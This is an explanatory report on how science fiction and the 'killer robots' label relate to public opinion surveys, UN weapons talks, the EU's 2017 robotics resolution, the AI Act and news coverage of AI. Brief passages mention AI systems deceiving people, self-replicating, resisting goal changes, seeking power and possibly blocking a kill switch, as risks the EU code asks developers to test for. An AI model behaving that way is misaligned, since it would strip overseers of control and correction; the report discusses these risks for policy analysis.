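### The survey experiment

Campaigners and their critics both assumed that the phrase "killer robots" sways the public. Kevin Young and Carpenter tested this assumption in a study published in 2018. They summarised the results in Good Authority, in reply to Ed Finn, who had just argued in the New York Times that stories about rogue machines are a dangerous guide to decisions about AI.

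The 2018 study very probably used interviews from May 2013, about a month after the campaign's launch, when few respondents can have heard of it. *US Public Opinion on Autonomous Weapons* (Carpenter, 2013) describes a survey of 1,000 people by the polling company YouGov from 10 to 12 May 2013, with respondents matched to the population on characteristics such as age, race, region, education and party. Carpenter's 2014 article describes the same survey and mentions the film questions.

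The researchers varied the label and the order of the questions. They tested the label separately for each of the two questions about the weapons.

| What varied | Half the sample | The other half | Effect on the public at large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label, in a question about letting machines choose targets | Dry military terms, with "weapons" | "Lethal robots" | Within the margin of error |
| Label, in a question about a campaign for a ban | "Fully autonomous weapons" | "Killer robots" | Within the margin of error |
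| Order of questions | Films first, then attitudes | Attitudes first, then films | Not significant |

The film questions asked respondents which of a number of Hollywood films and franchises they had seen, several of them featuring killer robots. The priming consisted of asking these questions first.

Opposition was high in every version. openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* reports Carpenter's finding that, overall, 55% of respondents opposed the weapons, nearly 40% strongly, and 53% supported a campaign to ban them. When she first published the results, Carpenter noted that military personnel, veterans and their families were more opposed than the general public, and that active-duty troops were the most opposed of all. These groups know more than most people about real weapons, so they are unlikely to be the most easily scared by a film.

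Heavy viewers of science fiction were more likely to oppose autonomous weapons, and priming strengthened the opposition among the keenest of them. Carpenter's 2014 article had reported no effect of having seen *The Terminator*. The two findings are compatible, because the number of such films a person has seen distinguishes people better than whether they have seen *The Terminator*, which so many Americans have.

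The most solid result is that the half of the sample who never heard the words "killer robots" or "lethal robots" opposed the weapons about as much as the other half. So the campaign's name can't have produced the majority against the weapons. This refutes the simplest version of McNeal's charge, at least for the American public in 2013.

The experiment is much weaker evidence that the label has no effect. The margin of error was 3.6 percentage points for the whole sample and about seven points for a comparison between two halves. If "killer robots" had raised opposition by three or four points, enough to matter in a close vote, a survey of this size would probably have missed it. The order test is also limited because, as noted earlier, it measures only the effect of a reminder. A question about machines that choose whom to kill may itself remind people of the Terminator, in which case both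 halves of the sample had been primed.

The link between watching a lot of science fiction and opposition is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign people to watch films. They did control the order of the questions, so the extra opposition among primed fans looks more like a real effect of the reminder. But that finding comes from a small part of a sample of 1,000, where a few unusual respondents can shift the figures, so another survey would need to repeat it before anyone could rely on it much.

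Respondents also explained their answers in their own words, and few mentioned science fiction. Most opponents gave moral reasons, including the need for human judgement and for someone to be accountable for mistakes. Young and Carpenter conclude that legitimate fears about the weapons explain the opposition better than activists' language does. That is reasonable, but some respondents did worry about robots going haywire, as the rogue computer does in fiction, and people can take a fear from a film without mentioning the film.

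Campaigners told Carpenter that the "killer robots" label was mainly meant to engage the media, and she thought it had worked. The survey could not have detected this effect because it sampled the public, not editors or the delegates who read their coverage.

### Horowitz and Carpenter on measuring opinion

Public opinion mattered to the campaign for legal as well as political reasons. Under the Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague Convention of 1899, people remain protected by the "dictates of the public conscience" even when no treaty covers a practice in war. Human Rights Watch argued that killer robots violate the clause. Carpenter ran her 2013 survey to find out whether the public felt revulsion at these weapons.

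In a 2016 article, the political scientist Michael Horowitz reported asking a new sample a version of her question. He told some respondents that the weapons would protect American troops from attack, and others that they were more effective than the alternatives. Support rose when the weapons looked more necessary. He concluded that opposition depends on context and that it was "too early" to claim that the weapons violate the public conscience.

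Carpenter answered on Duck of Minerva. Her main complaint was that leading questions skew the answers. If she had told respondents about weapons that "turned on their masters" or slaughtered civilians, she wrote, Horowitz would have been the first to object. She also thought his scenarios presented the weapons' advantages as facts and left out the drawbacks. She argued that conscience is different from a calculation of benefits. Some people will accept torture if a survey assures them that it works and that a bomb is ticking, but in her view this doesn't show that they have no moral objection to it. She pointed out that Horowitz's own baseline, without any scenario, supported her view, with 48% opposed to the weapons and 38% in favor.

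Horowitz accepted the baseline and most of the rest. He denied that his scenarios were all favourable, since he had told some respondents that the weapons were no more effective than other weapons. He had left out a scenario in which they were worse because Carpenter had already shown that people opposed them, and he wanted to find out how much that opposition would soften. He also doubted that a question without context is neutral. Most people know little about foreign policy and may make up an opinion on the spot, and someone who dislikes all weapons will object to an autonomous one even if the autonomy doesn't bother them.

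Carpenter and Horowitz agreed about nearly all the data but disagreed about what counts as the public's view. Carpenter's method captures the first reaction of people who have heard no arguments, while Horowitz's gives some idea of how much of that reaction would remain after a government had made its case. The Martens Clause doesn't specify which of these is the public conscience, and lawyers differ on how to interpret it. Horowitz's question seems more urgent for a campaign that hopes to keep public support through a real war, but Carpenter was right that a fair test of how much opinion can shift should include arguments on both sides.

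Neither researcher tested the scenario closest to the films, in which a weapon escapes its operators' control, so their exchange does not show how much that fear contributes to the opposition.

### Why people object

*Algorithmic Aversion?* comes closer to an answer. The researchers gave each of 999 Americans one of five versions of a story about a UN-mandated operation against insurgents, in which a commander must choose between a remote-controlled drone and an autonomous one. The versions differed in how likely each drone was to hit the wrong target and in whether the story named military officers as responsible for civilian deaths. Participants then chose a drone. A follow-up survey measured how much the same people cared about human dignity, the idea that a machine that kills people treats them as objects.

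Most participants were initially averse to the autonomous drone, but many switched when they learned that it was even slightly less likely to misidentify a target. Stating that officers would take responsibility made no detectable difference. Concern for dignity was associated with opposition, but the evidence was limited.

The study distinguishes objections that better technology could remove, such as mistakes, from those it could not, such as the affront to dignity. Its results suggest that much public opposition is of the first type. This is awkward for the campaign, whose supporters often present the ban as a moral line. It also seems at odds with Carpenter's survey, in which opponents mostly gave moral reasons. People may offer a principle when asked to explain themselves and still change their minds when the numbers change. Or the scenario may have pushed them to think about numbers,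 which is the complaint Carpenter had made about Horowitz.

The study mentions the films only as a possible source of the fear of error. It cites Scharre's description of an intuition about "robots run amok", which treats autonomous systems as prone to spiral out of control, and suggests that apocalyptic images in popular culture may feed it. It does not test this link. If the suggestion is right, the films push people towards a worry that is partly sound, since automated systems do make lethal mistakes. Patriot missile batteries, for example, have misidentified friendly aircraft as enemy missiles. But the influence can't be very deep if a small difference in stated error rates is enough to overcome it, because people who expected a weapon to become Skynet would hardly be reassured by slightly fewer errors.

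### The talks in Geneva

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states that decides by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons there for more than a decade, and in 2016 they set up a formal group of experts. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted negotiations on an agreement to begin by the end of 2026. The International Committee of the Red Cross called for binding rules within a year, and Guterres and Pope Leo XIV backed the call.

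The convention's review conference opened on 16 November 2026 and ended early on 21 November. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that countries will "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment to make it binding. NPR's *Killer robots* (2026) quotes campaigners who called the deal a "nothing burger".

Most states supported a binding treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 supporters at the midpoint of the conference, and The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* put the figure at around 100. Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reported the campaign's larger total of 130, which must include countries outside the convention.

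The opposition came mainly from states that make or want the weapons. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026), which draws on Politico's reporting, describes how Russia blocked formal negotiations all week, so delegates had to meet informally to get around its veto. The United States, which had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October, proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their demands in the final hours because they feared going home with nothing.

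Science fiction explains little of this. In 2014 opponents in Geneva were calling the weapons hype, but that is hard to say now that armed drones are killing civilians in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza, even if people still control most of them. Military advantage is reason enough for Russia and the United States to want to avoid restrictions. The campaign's name has meanwhile become the ordinary term for the subject, and headlines on all these reports use it. The name won the attention campaigners hoped for but did not produce a treaty.

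Current proposals include a sober version of the concern closest to the films. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, as well as systems whose functioning and effects humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control. The second ban could cover a weapon that has no will of its own. The expert group has until 2028 to propose whether such a rule should be binding.

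## The European Parliament's robot resolution of 2017

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted, by a large majority, a resolution on robots whose first stated reason begins with Frankenstein's monster. The campaigners against killer robots, by contrast, kept films out of the papers they wrote for governments.

In its 2017 resolution, *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, the European Parliament asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to draft rules on who pays when a robot causes damage. The resolution itself did not create any law, and only the Commission can normally propose legislation. The opening "whereas" clauses, called recitals, give Parliament's reasons. The numbered paragraphs contain its requests, and an annex adds a charter for engineers, designers and users.

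Mady Delvaux, a socialist from Luxembourg in her first term, was the resolution's rapporteur, the member who drafts the text and steers it through Parliament. She had lobbied her colleagues on the legal affairs committee for a working group on robots, which they set up in January 2015. She is unlikely to have taken her ideas from films, since she said in Robohub's *The Robot Economy* (2016), "I didn't know anything about robots, and I don't like science fiction." In the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the committee gave legal and commercial reasons for acting. Robots were moving out of factories and into public settings, and member states were writing different rules that could split the market.

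### Frankenstein and Asimov in the recitals

The resolution's first recital cites Frankenstein's monster, Pygmalion, the Golem of Prague and Karel Čapek's robot as evidence that people "have fantasised about the possibility of building intelligent machines". It does not mention revolt, and in the Pygmalion story the statue comes to life and marries its maker. The next recital turns to a new industrial revolution, and nothing later in the text depends on the four stories.

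Isaac Asimov features more prominently. Under the Laws of Robotics he invented for his short stories, a robot must not harm a human being or let one come to harm, must obey people unless that would break the first law, and must protect itself unless that would break either of the first two. He later added a law protecting humanity as a whole, which overrides the others. Parliament declared that the laws should be read as applying to the people who design, make and operate robots, because the laws cannot be converted into machine code.

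In *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, a study the committee had commissioned from a French law lecturer, Nevejans (2016) called it a mistake to apply Asimov's laws to engineers. She wrote that Asimov addressed the laws to robots and kept them vague to make his plots more interesting. Asimov, the only author whom Parliament treated as a source of rules, also wrote against the Western image of the robot that rises up against its maker, as Nevejans noted. Parliament kept the recital anyway, but it has had no practical effect because a recital on its own imposes no duties on engineers.

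Delvaux herself did not defend the reference to Asimov's Laws for long. In *Standardising the Rights of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, she wrote that they were "excellent for writing fiction" but no use for regulating real robots. The footnotes also suggest little familiarity with Asimov's work. The draft cites the story that introduced the laws as "Runabout". The final version corrects the title to "Runaround" but dates the story to 1943 instead of 1942.

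Fiction, or something close to it, had a bigger place in Delvaux's first draft, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2016).

| Subject | Draft, May 2016 | Resolution, February 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| AI that surpasses human intellect | Possible within a few decades, with a threat to human control and perhaps to "the survival of the species" | Possible in the long term; no threat mentioned |
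| Asimov's Laws | Addressed to people until robots become self-aware, "if ever" | Addressed to people; nothing about self-awareness |
| Electronic persons | Would have "specific rights and obligations" | Would have to make good the damage they cause, "in the long run"; no mention of rights |
| Compensation fund | Could also take in payments to robots for their services | No mention of such payments |
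| Human control | No clause | Humans must have control over intelligent machines "at all times" |

The editing was hasty in places. The paragraph on the fund still says the fund would "not only" compensate victims, and the second half of the sentence is missing.

Nevejans finished her study in October 2016, between the two versions. It objected to the passages on self-awareness and rights and may have influenced the cuts, although several other committees were also asking for changes. But she accepted some ideas that resemble film plots. She considered the fear of losing control of AI partly justified, citing warnings by Bill Gates, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk in 2014 and 2015, and she praised the draft for stressing control. She also thought that conscious robots could doom humanity through natural selection, and wanted strict regulation of any research that might produce them. Members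 removed the warning about survival, which she had supported, but kept the reference to Asimov, which she had not supported.

### Liability, the register and the kill switch

Most of the resolution concerns ordinary matters such as drones, data protection, surgeons' training and job forecasts. The central problem it addresses is liability in civil law. Under the EU's product liability directive of 1985, a victim had to prove the damage, a defect in the product and a causal link between the two. A robot that learns from experience might injure someone even though its maker had left no defect in it and its owner had not been careless, and the victim might then have nobody to sue.

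Parliament asked the Commission to evaluate two approaches to liability. Under strict liability, the victim would have to prove only the damage and its link to the robot's harmful functioning. Under a risk-management approach, the person best placed to reduce the risk would be liable, even if they had not been careless. Members also wanted a trainer's responsibility to increase with the length of the robot's training, and said that, for the time being, "the responsibility must lie with a human and not a robot".

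The other main requests were practical too:

- The Commission should consider compulsory insurance for some kinds of robot, as for cars, with a fund for uninsured damage. Manufacturers and owners who paid into a fund might have their liability limited.
- An EU register should list advanced robots where necessary. A robot's number would let anyone dealing with it look up the fund behind it. Delvaux compared the register to the one for cars.
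- Advanced robots should carry a "black box" that records their operations and the logic behind their decisions.
- The Commission should consider a European agency for robotics and AI to supply technical, ethical and regulatory expertise.

In the resolution's annex, one of the 13 recommendations to designers is to include "obvious opt-out mechanisms (kill switches)" where these are consistent with "reasonable design objectives". Reporting the committee's vote in January 2017, the Daily Mail said the switches would prevent a Terminator-style rise of the machines. But EU law already required emergency stops on most industrial machinery, so the idea need not have come from film. The annex also does not address the possibility that a machine might try to stop people from using the switch, which is what makes the switch dramatic in fiction.

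That leaves few provisions that can plausibly be traced to the stories. The list of mythical and literary creatures and the Asimov recital come directly from them. The demand for human control and the sentence about AI surpassing human intellect could have come from films, but could as easily have come from the scientists and businessmen whose warnings Nevejans cited.

### The quarrel over electronic persons

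Parliament asked the Commission to study six options, the last of which was a legal status for the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. IEEE Spectrum's *Building Robots Without Ever Having to Say You’re Sorry* said that everyone had noticed this passage halfway through the report, perhaps because catastrophes with HAL 9000 and Skynet are more fun to think about than robot insurance. In Robohub's *Thoughts on the EU’s draft report on robotics* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield called it a great shame that headlines had focused on personhood rather than the proposed code of ethics.

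Some members had already raised fiction in the debate before the vote. The European Parliament's *Przepisy prawa cywilnego dotyczące robotyki* (2017), the Polish edition of the debate, prints most speeches in their original language. Kaja Kallas of Estonia warned against thinking about robots "in terms of Star Wars and Terminator". She objected that electronic personality would shift responsibility away from the people who use robots. Dita Charanzová, a Czech, was honoured by the reference to her country's literature but thought it wrong to mix science fiction with liability, and she dismissed electronic persons as "pure science fiction".

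In an open letter to the Commission in April 2018, organised by Nevejans, experts in AI, robotics, law and medicine made the same charge. The letter had 156 signatories from 14 countries at first and 220 later, including Noel Sharkey, the roboticist who had campaigned against killer robots. It said that the view of robots behind the proposal was "distorted by science fiction and a few recent sensational press announcements" (quoted in Cuddy, 2018, *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*). According to Gizmodo, the signatories also complained that Parliament overestimated what even the most advanced robots could do and had a superficial understanding of their unpredictability. They rejected its claim that nobody could prove liability when a self-learning machine did harm.

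The signatories' legal argument had already appeared in Nevejans' study. A company can be a legal person because people stand behind it and act for it. If a person also stands behind the robot, electronic personality is an elaborate way of holding that person responsible. If nobody does, the law would be treating a machine without a will of its own as an actor. Nevejans asked whether a care robot with rights could demand a salary before looking after a patient. The signatories were also worried about manufacturers' liability. Nevejans told Delcker (2018), in *Europe divided over robot ‘personhood’*, that personhood would "erase the responsibility of manufacturers", and Sharkey called it a "slimy way" for manufacturers to escape their responsibility.

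Delvaux answered on 13 April that Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights and had only asked the Commission to explore the legal consequences, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*. In Leaders League's *Mady Delvaux-Stehres (European Parliament)* (2018), she explained that the status would work a little like a company's. She credited the proposal to lawyers, among them Andrea Bertolini of the Sant'Anna School in Pisa and Alain Bensoussan in Paris, who wanted a way to raise money for victims when a robot's autonomy meant that no one was liable. Andrejs Mamikins, a Latvian member, had defended the option on the same ground in a speech published by the European Parliament (2017). Delvaux acknowledged that companies might take bigger risks if they no longer answered for their products. She preferred risk management, and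 she told Delcker that Parliament might eventually conclude that electronic personality was not a good idea.

Delvaux's account of the proposal's origin is more convincing. Legal personality for non-human entities goes back at least to the thirteenth century, when Pope Innocent IV granted it to monasteries, and the lawyers she named were concerned with compensation. The letter's reference to press announcements also does little to explain the 2017 vote. Sharkey's example of misleading publicity was the humanoid robot Sophia, which Saudi Arabia made a citizen only eight months after the resolution.

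The critics had a better case about the wording. The draft discussed self-aware robots, rights for electronic persons and payments to robots, under a heading that started with Frankenstein, so readers could easily conclude that its supporters imagined artificial people. Fiction had little influence on the proposal itself but a good deal on how people received it, and the stories in the recitals made it easier to ridicule. The objection about manufacturers' incentives was more serious and did not depend on any view of science fiction, and Delvaux conceded much of it.

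### What became of the proposals

The Commission was non-committal from the start. Carlos Moedas, the research commissioner, told the plenary in 2017 that existing laws on machinery, product safety and data already covered robots, that the Commission was evaluating the liability directive, and that it needed wider consultation before drawing conclusions. In its AI strategy of April 2018, the Commission promised ethical guidelines and more work on liability but did not take up electronic personality. In November 2019 a Commission-appointed expert group concluded that autonomous systems did not need legal personality, because existing persons and bodies could and should answer for the harm. Parliament agreed in a resolution of October 2020, in effect withdrawing its own suggestion of electronic personality.

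The AI Act of 2024 places its duties on the companies and people who develop, sell or use AI systems, and gives the systems no legal personality. It includes provisions similar to some of the resolution's plainer requests, such as an EU database of high-risk systems and a requirement that the people overseeing such a system can interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar. Many others were asking for the same things by then, so the resolution deserves only part of the credit. The EU revised its product liability directive in 2024 to cover software, but the Commission dropped a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

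The computer scientist Joanna Bryson was still answering supporters of legal personhood for software in May 2026. Bryson (2026) argued in *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy* that nobody can build an artefact that is a human being's peer, so granting one personhood would damage justice and democracy.

### Loss of control in the 2025 code

The concern that members had cut from Delvaux's draft later reappeared in EU AI policy. The AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models that carry "systemic risk", meaning roughly the most capable models, whose failures could have large effects across the EU. A code of practice published in July 2025 sets out how developers can meet those duties and names four risks they must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control.

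The code links loss of control to behaviour such as deceiving people, self-replication, resisting changes to goals and seeking power. HAL or Skynet does most of these things, but the code cites no fiction, and the list more likely came from researchers. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the international review of evidence on AI safety, chaired one of the groups that drafted the code, and laboratories were already testing models for several of the behaviours listed. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused, but a developer that doesn't sign must still show that it complies with the act.

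The code differs from the deleted 2016 recital partly in being more useful. The recital was about humanity's destiny and gave nobody a task. Under the code, a company should test for particular behaviours, decide in advance how much risk it will accept, and hold a model back if the risk is higher. The code also covers systems that Parliament had left out. In 2017 members defined a smart robot as having "at least a minor physical support", so a language model running in a data centre would not obviously have counted.

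## The Terminator in news coverage of AI

Emilia Javorsky, who directs the Futures program at the Future of Life Institute, recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that in the early days "every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it". The institute's own film, *Slaughterbots*, was also frightening, but Javorsky objects that the Terminator makes people afraid of the wrong thing, because it suggests a machine with a "Machiavellian soul" when real systems have no malevolence.

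Her memory may well be accurate, but articles about an organisation that warns of danger are a poor sample of AI coverage. Many AI researchers complain more broadly that sensational reporting has turned the public against their field. Several teams have tested parts of this claim, mostly by counting words rather than pictures.

### Thirty years of the New York Times

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched the more than three million articles the New York Times published between January 1986 and May 2016 for paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". They found just over 8,000, and paid three online workers per paragraph to rate its attitude to the future of AI on a five-point scale from pessimistic to optimistic. The workers also marked which hopes and concerns from a fixed list the paragraph expressed.

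Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the period. Both kinds multiplied after 2009, when the paper began writing about AI much more often. But the share of AI articles that expressed worry about losing control of AI more than tripled from its level in the 1980s.

Fast and Horvitz defined this worry as people losing control of powerful AI systems, and gave Skynet and *Ex Machina* as examples. The two computer scientists didn't need to attract newspaper readers, but they still used films to explain the category quickly, as we would expect if the legibility claim is right. Using films this way also means their count can't distinguish jokes about Skynet from serious reports.

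The films don't seem to have caused the increase. The newspaper's keywords linked AI with science fiction most strongly in the early 1990s, long before worry about control rose sharply. The passages Fast and Horvitz quote are about real people. One, from 2009, describes computer scientists debating whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Another, from 2015, explains why Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking were worried. Horvitz himself had co-chaired the scientific panel whose 2009 meeting made the newspaper's front page.

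However, the workers found only 231 mentions of loss of control in 30 years, or about 3% of the paragraphs. A paragraph counted if even one worker ticked it. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, they found that about one paragraph in five was mislabelled. Requiring two ticks removed the errors but missed 41% of the genuine cases.

### The "Terminator Syndrome"

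Colin Garvey and Chandler Maskal, in *Sentiment Analysis of the News Media on Artificial Intelligence* (2020), examined the researchers' complaint that negative coverage, particularly pictures from *The Terminator*, is to blame for public concern about AI. They named this belief the "Terminator Syndrome" and argued that it can prevent conversation with the public. They ran news from 1956 to 2018 through Google's commercial sentiment analysis tool, which scores how positive or negative a text sounds, and found no support for the claim that coverage was negative.

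Studies of particular kinds of coverage mostly agree. Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) examined the general press in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*. Virginia Tech's *How certain media talk about AI* (2023) describes a comparison of liberal and conservative outlets. *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* includes a count of health stories, and *Quality of science journalism in the age of Artificial Intelligence* covers European science reporting.

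| Study | Coverage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chuan and colleagues | Five major American newspapers, 2009 to 2018 | Mostly business and technology stories; benefits came up more often than risks |
| Virginia Tech | Over 7,500 articles in American outlets, May 2019 to May 2021 | Liberal outlets more negative than conservative ones |
| *Population health AI researchers' perceptions of the public portrayal of AI* | 90 newspaper articles on AI in health, 79 of them British | 78 hopeful, 8 balanced, 4 negative |
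| *Quality of science journalism in the age of Artificial Intelligence* | 40 European science news articles | 34 positive or neutral |

Even the liberal outlets' negativity about AI has little to do with rogue computers. Neuroscience News' *Partisan Media Bias Shapes AI Sentiment* attributes it partly to concern that AI would amplify society's existing biases.

### Coverage since ChatGPT

These samples mostly end before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and coverage has since become more negative. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) covers popular free English-language news sites in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. Attention to AI rose tenfold after the launch, and articles linked AI more closely with danger. *The guarded engagement loop* (June 2026) cites a large study of headlines around the world. Most were neutral, but negative headlines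 outnumbered positive ones, and about 24% of headlines in richer countries were negative. The finding that the press is positive about AI is therefore out of date, at least for headlines.

More negative coverage of AI does not necessarily mean more references to the Terminator. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) categorizes the risks reported by news outlets in 27 countries. Harms to society ranked first, followed by threats to legal rights and harmful content, with existential risks (those that threaten humanity's survival) well behind. Its companion, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), compares six countries and finds that the ranking of risks differs between them, and between left-leaning and right-leaning outlets in the United States. Even the existential category covers more than rogue computers, because people could also cause a catastrophe by misusing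 a system that follows its instructions.

### Why the pictures differ from the text

In December 2018 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, and the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge published *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a report on how people in the English-speaking West imagine AI. The report calls the Terminator the "image of choice" for many British print and online outlets when they discuss AI safety.

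The report came out of four workshops with more than 150 academics, journalists, officials and others. The claim is plausible and fits Javorsky's experience, but it is an informed impression, since nobody had counted the pictures. The report recommended a proper study of British coverage because existing work had dealt only with the New York Times.

The claim is also about stories on AI safety in particular, which helps explain how the pictures and the text can both be as described. Loss of control was a rare subject in the New York Times. An editor can illustrate a story about a cancer scan with a photograph of a hospital, but there are no photographs of a machine that has escaped its makers. If the Terminator appears mainly with the few stories about losing control, readers could see it every time they read about AI safety even while most coverage of AI stayed hopeful.

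The Royal Society and its partners gave a commercial explanation for the choice, saying that outlets short of money and time draw on a small stock of familiar, sensational images because they need readers' attention to sell advertising. Sarah O'Connor, the Financial Times's employment correspondent, told the House of Lords committee that produced *AI in the UK* (April 2018) that an article with "robots" or "artificial intelligence" in its headline was guaranteed twice as many clicks. A reporter's balanced article can therefore appear under a headline and picture chosen to attract readers.

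The text of news stories also mixes hope and alarm. In *From Skynet to Siri*, a University of Delaware master's thesis, Obozintsev (2018) analysed 64 items from three major newspapers and a cable news network. Most portrayed AI positively. The two most common frames were social progress and "Pandora's box", the story of Frankenstein's monster and runaway science. Both can appear in one article, which might mention the monster in the first paragraph and discuss medical benefits in the rest.

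Sentiment analysis handles such an article badly. It scores the emotional tone of the language, and Fast and Horvitz used human readers because they warned that tone does not capture optimism or pessimism about the future. A calm account of how a machine might wipe out humanity could score as neutral, and a hopeful story about a cancer treatment could score as negative because of words like "tumour" and "death". *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* adds that tools like the one Garvey and Maskal used are black boxes, so it is hard to tell what a score means.

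Garvey and Maskal's result still makes it unlikely that the press was generally hostile to AI before 2018. But scoring the text of articles doesn't measure how often a picture of the Terminator appeared above them, or how the picture affected people who saw it.

### What the British reports objected to

The Royal Society's report treats the Terminator as one example of a wider problem: stories give AI a body. Film-makers need actors, and people tend to picture any intelligent being as human. These bodies are usually exaggeratedly male or female, like the muscular Terminator or the conventionally beautiful Ava in *Ex Machina*. Stock pictures of robots in news stories tend to show a white plastic man with European features, which the report connects to the racist association of whiteness with intelligence. Japanese fiction more often presents intelligent machines as friends or tools, the best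 known being Doraemon, a podgy blue robot cat.

The report also criticises popular accounts that promise an end to disease and work or warn of enslavement and extinction. These extremes arise partly because a perfect world makes a dull story. The report argues that false fears could lead to excessive regulation and draw attention away from less dramatic problems such as biased decisions and lost privacy. Discussion of jobs also suffers if people think only of robots replacing workers one for one.

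But some workshop participants thought fear had done good in the past, because frightening images of nuclear power had helped make engineers in that industry take safety seriously. The report also suggests that researchers can use a familiar film to get people's attention and then explain what is wrong with it, much as the campaigners against killer robots did with their name.

The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018), which announced the report, presented more varied portrayals as a way to secure "public confidence in the potential of the technology". Witnesses to the Lords committee shared this concern and feared that AI would meet the same public hostility as genetically modified crops. However, a reassuring portrayal can mislead as badly as a frightening one, so securing public confidence is a different aim from accuracy.

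The Lords committee heard from 57 witnesses and received 223 written submissions. It concluded that many of the hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality" and that the real opportunities and risks were "far more mundane, yet still pressing". Many AI researchers told it that Hollywood and the press had given the public an unduly negative view of AI, and some said that talk of superintelligence drew attention away from immediate problems. Researchers have since tested this distraction argument in experiments.

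Other witnesses blamed researchers. Kathleen Richardson and Nika Mahnič said scientists exaggerated what AI could do in order to win grants. David Spiegelhalter, president of the Royal Statistical Society, accepted that the media printed "utter puff" but asked why AI researchers weren't working with journalists to get better stories published. The committee advised the government not to intervene in how the press reported AI or try to promote an entirely positive view of it.

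When the Lords debated the report that November, Lord Suri complained that everything from *The Terminator* to the *Avengers* series showed AI getting out of control (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence (Select Committee Report) Debate*, 2018).

The committee's claims about the public image of AI were well supported, but its case for setting aside superintelligence was weaker. It did so partly because it saw "little to no progress" towards machines with general intelligence. The day after publication, The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* (2018) objected to this dismissal, noting that Stephen Hawking had taken the danger seriously. Later developments have supported that objection more than the committee's judgement, and by 2025 the EU's code of practice included loss of control. A fear can deserve attention even if it resembles a bad film, but the resemblance may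 have made this one easier to dismiss in 2018.

### Replacing the pictures

In the Royal Society's report, workshop participants suggested replacing the robot with bees, ants and octopuses, as examples of intelligence without a human shape, or with companies, social networks and daily life. The report's cover, however, shows the Turk, an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine in the form of a man.

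Editors have been slow to stop illustrating AI stories with the Terminator. In an article about the report, Gaskell (2019) hoped for a more realistic account of AI, but the article appeared on the website RealKM under a picture adapted from *Terminator 3*. In March 2024 the Independent reported a debate in which peers again heard that films had stoked fears of AI. The story, *Hollywood has 'helped to fan flames of fear about AI', peers hear* (Lynch, 2024), ran with a photograph whose caption named *The Terminator*. Both images at least suited the subject and, unlike a photograph of a server, let readers see at a glance what the article was about.

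The most direct attempt to replace Terminator pictures is Better Images of AI, a free online picture library launched in 2021 and coordinated by the British non-profit We and AI. It offers editors alternatives to humanoid robots and glowing blue brains. The Future of Life Institute has focused on stories instead of pictures. It ran a competition to imagine futures with friendly AI and helped to set up a contest for television scripts about fair uses of the technology. The winning script was still about a murder, set in a town where AI serves everyone equally.

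There is little evidence on whether this coverage affects readers. Obozintsev gave students one of four versions of a news article, which framed AI as social progress, as a Pandora's box, as both or as neither. The article with both frames produced stronger positive emotions, but the frames otherwise made no detectable difference to what the students felt or thought about AI. In their own words, however, students mentioned threatening computers and killer robots often enough that Obozintsev concluded people get their basic understanding of AI from entertainment. As with the surveys on autonomous weapons, one more reminder of these stories may add little to what people have absorbed over many years.

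Obozintsev's experiment varied the words but not the pictures, and a picture could have a different effect. Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position* that images of robots threatening mankind, combined with the human habit of seeing minds in machines, make people too ready to believe inflated claims about what AI can do. If so, a picture of the Terminator above an article might lead readers to overrate AI as well as fear it. Obozintsev's design could test this by showing readers the same article with a picture of the Terminator, with a photograph of a data centre or with no picture.

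## Surveys of what the public fears and where the fears come from

*Scary Robots*, by Cave, Coughlan and Dihal, surveyed 1,078 people about whether they feared AI and what frightened them, which counting headlines cannot establish. The survey used a market research panel run for the BBC, and the sample was weighted to represent the UK population. Two of the three researchers had also worked on the Royal Society's report on portrayals of AI, which included a complaint about the Terminator.

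### Four hopes and four fears

The questions came from a scheme that Cave and Dihal had drawn from English-language Western stories about intelligent machines. They argue that the stories express four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope to live longer, but fear becoming more machine than human in the process. They hope to be free from drudgery, but fear becoming useless. They hope machines will satisfy their desires, but fear losing interest in one another. They hope for power over their enemies, but fear that the machines supplying it will turn on them. The rogue computer belongs to this last pair.

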